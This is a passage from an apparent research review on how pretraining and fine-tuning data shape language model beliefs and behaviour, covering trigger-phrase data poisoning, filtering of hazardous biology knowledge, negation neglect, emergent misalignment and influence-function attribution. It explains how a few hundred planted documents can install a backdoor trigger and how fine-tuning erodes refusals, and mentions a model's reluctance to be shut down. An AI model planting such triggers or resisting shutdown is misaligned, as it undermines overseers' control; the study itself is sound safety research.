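A made-up trigger phrase occurs only in the planted documents, where gibberish always follows it. The frequency-copying formula therefore gives a ratio of 250/250, or 100%. Adding a hundred billion tokens of ordinary text doesn't change this ratio, because none of that text contains the trigger. The model then only needs to see enough examples to learn the pattern.

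This fits the earlier formula for voicing a stance, with the support ratio as the chance of voicing it once learned:

elicitation rate ≈ L(S) × S / (S + O)

S is the number of supporting documents, O is the number of opposing ones, and L(S) is the chance that the model has learned the stance from S documents. With no opposing documents, the fraction is 1 and only S matters. L(S) is close to 1 for a famous claim, so only the ratio of S to O matters.

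The table shows how 250 extra supporting documents would change the ratio for a new trigger phrase and for the two invented health claims used earlier.

| Context | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| New trigger phrase | No documents | 250 of 250 (100%) |
| Obscure root extract | 300 of 450 (67%) | 550 of 700 (79%) |
| Famous supplement | 40,000 of 130,000 (30.8%) | 40,250 of 130,250 (30.9%) |

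Raising the supplement's ratio to 50% would take 50,000 extra documents. Obscure claims are more vulnerable because a few hundred documents can both teach the model the claim and make up most of what it learns about the subject.

The same reasoning predicts when a share of the whole corpus should matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's general ability to predict clean text. All the clean text in the corpus is relevant to that ability, so it all competes with the corrupted text. They found that

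relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This fits the idea that the share matters when everything competes, but Halder and colleagues did not vary the count separately.

This reconciliation is a hypothesis, and the results for aligned and misaligned text already count against a simple version of it. None of these experiments varied supporting, opposing and unrelated documents independently. The test suggested for scripted Chinese news, which adds either opposing or unrelated text, would also work with a harmless trigger phrase. If the hypothesis is right, adding documents in which normal text follows the phrase should weaken the phrase's effect, while adding the same number of documents without the phrase should do almost nothing. The hypothesis would be wrong if both additions weakened the effect equally.

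The formula also applies only to pointed questions asked neutrally. A few hundred documents that hardly affect a model's default stance on a famous claim might still help it role-play a believer convincingly when prompted.

### Removing knowledge

Researchers can also test this link by deleting text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weaker filter used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

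The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, accuracy was about the same as guessing. Performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably change.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. A simpler way around the filter was to include a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could use the passage about as well as the unfiltered model could.

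O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods. In the last stage of training, they added versions of the biology documents that a language model had rewritten with incorrect information. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the documents, each rewritten separately, did not add up to a coherent set of false beliefs.

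### Removing a disposition

A model's tendency to comply with harmful requests depends less on specific facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that filtering alone slightly increased this tendency. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus and gave them all post-training that included safety examples. At first, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals and revealed differences between the models.

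| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus less safe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The above, plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small, and could be partly due to other differences between the safest pages and the rest of the web. The improvement from the added text is larger and grows at each step. Refusals and moral lessons supply context but also show the model how to respond, so the table doesn't show how much context alone would help.

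O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for the two filters' different results. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small set of documents, and a model can't infer it without them. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from many kinds of text. This explanation would also fit the 4chan experiment, in which toxic text made the base model more toxic but easier to control.

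A harmful stance usually involves both knowledge and a disposition. A model needs names, dates and supposed evidence to argue for an obscure conspiracy theory unprompted, and filtering the pretraining data could remove those details. Agreeing with a user who has just described the theory takes much less knowledge. Filtering should therefore be better at preventing a model from raising an obscure harmful claim unprompted than from agreeing with one in a leading question.

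Filtering did change a disposition in the experiment on AI behaviour, however, so the distinction is not absolute. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text by replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The base model's misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on the questions with matching documents and from 40% to 22% on the others. Adding aligned text to the unfiltered corpus instead reduced them to 9% and 6%, and doing both gave similar results.

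## Does it matter whether the texts agree and how they put the stance?

A count of supporting and opposing documents misses differences among documents on the same side. For example, 300 pages that give the same account of a false cure could affect a model differently from 300 pages that contradict one another. A model trained on a page that repeats a claim under a warning might also learn the claim rather than the warning.

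### One false rule or many separate errors

Krestnikov's experiment with mathematics problems, described in the first section, is the cleanest test of whether agreement between texts matters. It compared random errors with errors that all followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This misleads when a problem has many possible errors, as in the random condition, where the average was 12. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%, so the correct solution always scores higher than the error it is compared with, even though the model has no preference for the truth.

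Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over every possible error]

Each problem appears only twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copies these frequencies would therefore give the correct solution exactly 50% of the time, however many different errors were possible.

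At 86 million parameters, the model preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time against random errors, and 59.4% of the time with a second corpus. The figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the error in the corpus. Against the single false rule, models of four sizes preferred the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. When both solutions had the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, so the models had essentially no preference.

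A model that copied frequencies would give correct answers 59% of the probability if the corpus contained 44% more correct solutions than wrong ones. That advantage is modest, and smaller models didn't show it in the main experiment. However, the measure understates what small models have learned. The smallest gave correct answers only 64% of the probability even after training on a similar corpus with no errors.

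The advantage remained when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share predicted by frequency | Observed share | Observed share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

Agreement makes a bigger difference to what a model writes. When the largest models always picked the most likely token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. The gap was similar at 12 million parameters, where the share showed no preference for the truth. Random errors split their probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can become the most likely one even if its own probability doesn't rise.

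The same arithmetic applies to false claims. Suppose 10,000 documents attribute a disease to 20 different false causes, 500 documents each, and another 1,000 all attribute it to one other false cause. A model that reproduces these frequencies and always gives its most likely answer will name the cause found in the 1,000 documents. A small, coherent set of documents can therefore determine the model's answer despite a much larger set split among many claims, even if coherence has no effect on learning.

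This advantage depends on the question. Ten incompatible explanations of how a remedy works all support the answer "yes" when someone asks whether it works, but each supports a different answer when someone asks how.

### Why the compression explanation failed

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. A model that predicts text well is in effect storing it compactly. One rule covers thousands of solutions, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so training should favour whichever system takes less space to store. On this view, the more complicated a falsehood is, the more probability the model should assign to the truth instead.

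Two tests failed to support this. In the first, the corpus used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, which had looked like strong evidence for the theory, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second test used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. As the rule became more complicated, the correct solution again did better in comparisons with the error in the corpus, but the share did not rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the research.

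A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and drew the wrong answers from the same set of possible errors in each condition. When the error was chosen at random, the correct solution had a share of about 55% to 57%. When the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule that a model could learn, the share fell to 43% to 45%. The correct solution still had more probability than the particular error that the digit selected, so the drop doesn't prove that the models preferred the false system. They may have been less sure of the arithmetic.

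### Keeping track of who is writing

A model could also use agreement to estimate which sources are reliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page already contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next sentence better by assigning more probability to another falsehood.

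They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.09% of the events with certain labels were false. If the false ones were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

This is weak evidence about misinformation, because such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event. The clustering shows that events presented as not having happened appear together, but it doesn't show that unreliable articles contain several lies.

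The theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose a share ρ of passages contain only true statements and the rest contain random ones. If there are many possible false statements, a model that knows which kind of passage it is reading saves, on each later statement,

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit when half the passages are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network to begin separating true passages from false ones, though only long after it had memorised the facts. In Llama 3 8B, as the theory predicts, putting two false sentences rather than true ones before a factual statement made the correct ending about 4.5 times less likely.

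Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that models group authors by features such as formality and agreement with known facts, and learn a truthful and an untruthful kind of author. A model then infers from the prompt which kind is writing and answers accordingly.

To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a 2023 assistant, on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to 164 other questions about unrelated facts rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. But the model may have learned to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised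 the score only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance, though training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by invented authors. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" could equal 5 or 1. When some authors were reliable about every symbol, the model predicted that a reliable author would be right even about a symbol that author had never used. The model did not generalize this way when each author was right about different symbols, because the data then had no group of consistently truthful authors to learn from.

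These models represented both the true and the false answer internally, whichever author the prompt named. If larger models work similarly, training an assistant to be truthful might change which answer it picks without removing the false one. The persona account may also hold better at some points in training than at others. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3's ability to connect facts into a coherent persona came and went during pretraining.

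Style alone can affect which version of a fact a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with equal numbers of texts for each version. The model favoured the version written in newspaper style over the one in novel style on 64% of facts, and over the one in social media style on 61%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text on 60%.

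These preferences seem to depend on whether a source agrees with other text. When Li and colleagues added training data in which the novels usually agreed with the majority and the newspapers didn't, the preference reversed. The models therefore favoured sources that agreed with most of the text, whether or not those sources were right. If most of the relevant text makes a false claim, the same process could strengthen that falsehood.

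A harmful stance may therefore affect a model's default answer less if it appears in a thousand forum posts than if it appears in a thousand news articles. A prompt in the forum's style could still elicit it.

### When a warning fails

When a page repeats a false claim in order to reject it, researchers usually count the page as opposing the claim. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that training on such text can instead make a model support the claim, which they call negation neglect. They invented six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated thousands of documents presenting each as fact. They added several sentences before and after each document to say that the story was entirely false.

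In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 397B on the documents, training a separate model for each claim. They then asked 50 questions about each claim and measured how often the answers treated it as true.

| Training documents | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as fact | 92.4% |
| Same documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
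| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Claim denied within the sentence ("did not win") | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

The warnings made almost no difference, even when they came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. When the researchers put the documents with warnings into the prompt instead of the training data, the model treated the claim as true only 15.3% of the time. So it could understand the warnings, even though training on them didn't teach it to reject the claim.

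Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same problem in the much smaller Qwen3 8B. After training on documents whose opening and closing text described them as fictional, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Without those labels the figure was about 15%, so the labels didn't help. Penman then trained a separate program to adjust the updates each document makes to the model. With this program, the model identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents had no labels. A model can therefore learn a claim and also learn that it is false, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it both.

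Penman suggests that the balance of text may be responsible. If a 1,000-word article has a 100-word warning, most of the words the model learns to predict come from the article itself, and the model can predict them better by treating the article as true.

Even a denial within the sentence may be less effective during pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about which country a city is in. The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. The internal pattern that separated true from false simple statements reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. Post-training corrected the answers. Mayne and colleagues started from post-trained models, so their good results with "did not win" might not apply to a base model.

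These experiments probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary debunking. Each model was trained on thousands of documents about one claim in a short period, and little or nothing in the training data contradicted the claim apart from the warnings. A pretraining corpus mixes claims with everything else written about the subject. Fact-checking articles also tend to give the correct information and deny the claim directly, the two features that worked best. Maini and colleagues got better results by rewriting unsafe text with context than by removing it. Pages that reproduce a whole manifesto or advertisement under a short disclaimer are the greater danger.

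### Beliefs that the text never states

Text can also support a stance without stating it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models can work out an unstated fact from hints scattered across their training data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of beliefs about oneself.

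The researchers chose six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short reactions that someone who held it might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers then trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

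They then tested the models on situations written by clinicians. Each situation had six possible replies, one per belief, and the model's choice was the reply with the highest average probability per token. The main analysis covered kinds of thinking that weren't asked about in training, such as what a person remembers or how they explain an event. Before training, models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the figure for the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

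Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this shift. When the researchers trained a model only on the less revealing half of the reactions that reflected the belief, the shift was smaller but spread to other kinds of thinking just as well.

The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues looked at factual questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model could answer correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable version did.

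The framing of the reactions changed the size of the effect, but no framing removed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. As with negation neglect, the model still learned from text that wasn't presented as its own view.

Agreement mattered here too. Replacing some of the reactions with ones written from another belief made the model's choices less specific to the original belief, and it did so more than replacing them with neutral reactions. The loss of supporting text therefore doesn't explain the whole drop.

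The study is only indirect evidence about harmful stances, because its beliefs concern the speaker rather than vaccines or minorities, and the models trained only on the reactions. Some of the shift also occurred because certain replies became more likely in general. After Wu and colleagues corrected for each reply's probability regardless of the situation, only 6.1 points of the shift remained in Llama 3.1 8B, and the trained belief no longer stood out from similar ones. The change in "I don't know" answers is better evidence that the models learned more than a tone of voice.

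A comparable health document might be a parent's post discussing which other childhood illnesses to worry about now that the family has stopped vaccinating. If the post never mentions autism, Jia and colleagues' search for "vaccines" and "autism" would miss it.

### From counting documents to weighting them

A better measure of support would give each document a weight for its influence and a direction for what the model learns from it, which may differ from what the author meant:

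effective support ratio = total weight of documents that teach support / total weight of documents that teach either side

The famous supplement has 40,000 supporting documents and 90,000 opposing ones, so its ordinary support ratio is 31%. Suppose 18,000 of the opposing documents reproduce advertisements under a disclaimer, and the model learns support from all of them. The ratio rises to 58,000 / 130,000, or 45%. Suppose the count also left out 20,000 documents that imply the supplement works without stating it outright. If each has the same weight as an explicit endorsement, the ratio becomes 78,000 / 150,000, or 52%. A model that always picks the most likely answer would then switch from "no" to "yes".

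Those assumptions are deliberately extreme, since nobody has measured the weights in a real corpus. They show how mislabelled and missing documents could hide a link between training text and answers. This could be one reason the support ratio only weakly predicted models' answers to false health claims, although the small number of claims is enough to explain the weak result.

The finding about coherent errors has some support outside mathematics. Krestnikov also changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance by replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they didn't filter out a consistent falsehood there either. The matching test with random replacements is uninformative because there were too many possible false paragraphs to sum over.

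Health claims differ from both experiments because the corpus contains a large body of related knowledge. A false cure may come with a consistent story and still conflict with text about anatomy, chemistry and clinical trials. In one variation, Krestnikov added checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of problem. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%. This result relies on the flawed pairwise measure, but it suggests that a model is less likely to prefer a coherent falsehood when other text exposes its errors.

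Political and extremist stances often rest on values, which calculations and clinical trials cannot disprove. Coherence might therefore help an ideology more than a false cure. O'Brien and colleagues ran the closest test on a harmful subject, but their altered biology texts contained false facts rather than an ideology. They did not compare these texts with false documents that agreed with one another, so the effect of coherence on a harmful stance remains untested.

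## Can data attribution trace a stance to the documents behind it?

Computing the effective support ratio requires a weight for every document, and data attribution is the most direct way to estimate these weights. Attribution methods estimate how a model's output would have differed if the model had never trained on a given document. A page that reprints an advertisement under a disclaimer could then count as support for the advertisement's claim, regardless of how a classifier labeled the page.

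Let f be the output of interest, such as the log-odds of "yes" when someone asks whether the supplement cures arthritis. If θ stands for the model's parameters after normal training and θ₋z for its parameters after training without document z, then

contribution of z = f(θ) − f(θ₋z)

Measuring a document's effect on a model directly means retraining the model without that document. Doing this for all 365 million documents in C4 would take 365 million training runs. Even that might not be enough, because the effect of one document is usually smaller than the chance differences between runs.

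### The influence function

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the contribution from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss (prediction penalty) over N documents. The gradient of the average loss, which lists how fast it changes as each parameter changes, is zero at that point. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters shift slightly, to a point where

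∇(average loss) + ε∇L(z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how the gradient changes as the parameters move. By the chain rule, the effect on the output is

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Training on z moves the parameters in the direction −∇L(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks this movement in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying by ∇f converts the remaining movement into a change in the answer. Setting ε to 1/N gives the effect of adding a copy of z, and −1/N gives the effect of removing z.

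The frequency-copying model provides a simple check of the formula. Suppose the model's only parameter is the log-odds of "yes", and its corpus is the 300 documents supporting the claim about the root extract and the 150 opposing it. The formula then reduces to 1/300 for each supporting document and −1/150 for each opposing one. By this formula, removing one supporting document should lower the log-odds by 0.00333, and the exact figure is 0.00334. But removing all 300 should lower the log-odds by 1, leaving a 42% chance of "yes", while the true chance would be zero. An influence function is a linear approximation, so it works best for small changes to the corpus.

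### Making it affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating it in several steps:

1. Real training stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, and H may then have no usable inverse. They replaced it with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to the diagonal (damping) so that an inverse always exists.
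2. They treated the layers of the network as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer.
3. They approximated each block as a product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million. A correction then rescales the result in each direction. The whole approximation goes by the name EK-FAC.
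4. They calculated ∇f · H⁻¹ once for each question, then multiplied the result by each document's gradient.

The last step still requires a gradient for every document, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) covered all of C4 with a method called TrackStar. It compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which researchers can store and reuse for any later question. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant documents otherwise tend to rank highly.

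### When two documents outweigh three

Suppose a corpus contains five documents about a third remedy. The table gives invented influence scores, which show how much each document would shift the log-odds of "yes" in a model with no leaning either way.

| Document | Label | Influence on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Supports | +0.03 |
| Forum post | Supports | +0.05 |
| Personal blog | Supports | +0.12 |
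| Summary of a clinical trial | Opposes | −0.15 |
| Fact check that answers the same question | Opposes | −0.25 |

A plain count gives a support ratio of 3/5, or 60%. Weighted by influence, the ratio is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%. The scores add up to −0.20, which would lower a model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 45%. A model that always picks the most likely answer would then output "no", although most of the documents support the remedy.

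Influence scores from a finished model, unlike those from an undecided one, would give a misleading ratio. In the root extract example, the 300 supporting documents have a total influence of 300 × 1/300, or 1, and the 150 opposing documents have a total of −1. The weighted ratio is therefore 50%, even though the model outputs "yes" 67% of the time. The same happens with any claim, because the gradients of all the documents add up to zero when the average loss is at its lowest, so each document on the rarer side gets a larger score. A researcher who wants to predict a stance from influence scores should calculate them before the model has learned the claim, or compare documents only with others on the same side.

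Adding up document scores can also mislead when documents overlap. If two pages carry the same advertisement, removing one may change little because the other remains, but removing both changes more. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) notes that the sum of document scores does not equal the effect of the group. It also distinguishes removing a document from slightly changing its weight, since an estimate of one effect doesn't establish the other.

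### Matching words

Searching for training documents that share wording with the answer takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for three OLMo models, whose training data runs to about 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by keyword. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

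Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer. A match is especially weak evidence about a stance because pages that debunk a claim often quote it.

Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer snippets. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same matching method to moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in the decision. The decision was probably just a few words long, so it could not have contained many. Even so, matching text reveals more about the source of a model's wording than about the reason for its stance.

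BM25, the standard keyword-ranking method, scores documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rarer words more weight, so it doesn't need exact matches. Chang and colleagues compared it with TrackStar on about 5,400 facts, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. They measured whether the top ten documents included one that stated the fact, and how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved document.

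| Method | Facts with a supporting document in the top ten | Average rise in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword ranking was better at finding documents that state the fact, but the documents TrackStar found had more effect on the finished model when it was given an extra training step on them. This test of effect favours gradient methods, because their scores estimate roughly what such a step would do. It also measures a document's effect on the finished model rather than its effect during pretraining.

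Some influential documents didn't mention the subject of the question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential document was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Similarly, a model might endorse the root extract because it was trained on many favourable pages about other herbal remedies. A search for the extract's name would miss those pages.

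### Behaviour and reasoning

Grosse and colleagues found more distant connections between training passages and a model's replies when they studied behaviour instead of facts. In one test, they looked for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems reluctant to part from the crew, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

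Larger models seemed to draw on text related by theme instead of wording. But Chang and colleagues found that larger models relied more on documents that state the fact in question. Both findings could be right, since some documents usually state a given fact outright, whereas an attitude can come from many kinds of text.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast between facts and mathematical reasoning. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that influenced reasoning often applied the same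 method to different numbers, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to different questions of the same type.

A harmful stance could depend on documents about its own topic or on documents about other topics. A model probably learns the details of a conspiracy theory from text about that theory, but it could learn a general habit of distrusting doctors from thousands of pages about other illnesses. That habit would fit the spillover between topics in the experiment with planted medical misinformation.

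Grosse and colleagues also found that word order mattered. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing them reduced the influence to almost zero. A page that names arthritis first and the remedy afterwards might therefore help a model answer "What cures arthritis?" but have little effect on its answer to "What does the supplement cure?".

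### Do the scores agree with retraining?

The main objection to influence functions is that they are often wrong for large neural networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then used several methods to find the examples behind each harmful reply. When half the examples were harmful, influence-based methods ranked a harmful example first in 83% to 95% of cases. When only 8% were harmful, they did so in at most 21% of cases, and for Llama 2 they did worse than random choice. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on the reply with its activity on each example, succeeded at least 96% of the time.

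Li and colleagues gave three reasons: the approximations to H are inaccurate, fine-tuning may stop before the loss settles, and a large change in parameters does not necessarily change behaviour much. But they assumed the harmful examples were the most influential for each harmful reply, and did not check this by removing individual examples and retraining.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) did retrain, and its result supports the objection. It trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and scored every document for its influence on toxic output. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the corpus reduced it by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

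They blamed document-level scoring. Common words such as "the" raised the scores of harmless pages, and a long page with one toxic passage got a single score for everything on it. They therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on non-toxic output. They then trained new models with a penalty for predicting the 2% of tokens they judged most toxic, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. The penalty is a stronger intervention than deletion, so better scores may not explain the whole improvement.

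Scores also depend on when in training researchers calculate them. A model learns common facts early, so by the end of training another document about them hardly changes the model. Chang and colleagues suggest this partly explains why fewer of the top-scoring documents stated the fact when it was very common. A famous false claim could show the same pattern. Each of the 46,000 documents in Dolma that link vaccines to autism might have almost no influence on the finished model, even if together they taught it the claim.

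Newer methods deal with this by following the whole training run instead of only its end. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that these methods don't need the loss to have settled. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. They tested it by removing a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, retraining, and comparing the new losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, as expected from a linear approximation.

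For each question, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training, so it is impractical for pretraining a large model. It also holds the starting parameters and the order of the documents fixed, so its predictions concern only one training run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict how the spread of outputs over many runs depends on the data. They show that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss has a single lowest point. This answers a theoretical objection to influence functions, but the approximations they need for large models can still be poor.

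In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on several tasks, and no method was best on all of them. For the task on facts, they replaced names in the training documents to break the overlap in wording. With Llama 3.1 8B, keyword ranking then found 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, and the best gradient method found 63%. Comparing the model's internal activity did just as well as the gradient method.

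Jiao and colleagues' test on toxic text is more relevant to harmful stances. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.70 on Llama 3.2 1B, but its score fell to 0.48 when they added examples of harmful requests with safe replies, such as refusals. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that judges the text itself, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A page that debunks a false cure resembles one that promotes it, much as these safe examples resemble unsafe ones, so attribution could confuse the two sides of a disputed claim.

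### Tracing bad advice and opinions

The best evidence that documents with the same label can have different effects comes from fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs per condition.

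| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

A plain count treats every example as equally harmful, so it would predict the same result for all three removals. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference either, so the influence scores contained information that the classifier's ratings did not. The classifier had done better in DATE-LM because the task there was to separate unsafe text from safe text, whereas here all the text was bad advice and the task was to find the examples that affected the model most.

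Scores from one model helped to filter another's data, but each model's own scores worked best. A document's influence therefore depends on the model, so researchers cannot calculate it once on an open model and apply the result unchanged to a commercial one. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports similar experiments on "evil" and sycophantic behaviour, including with a dataset of misaligned opinions, and also found that some examples in the same category were more harmful than others.

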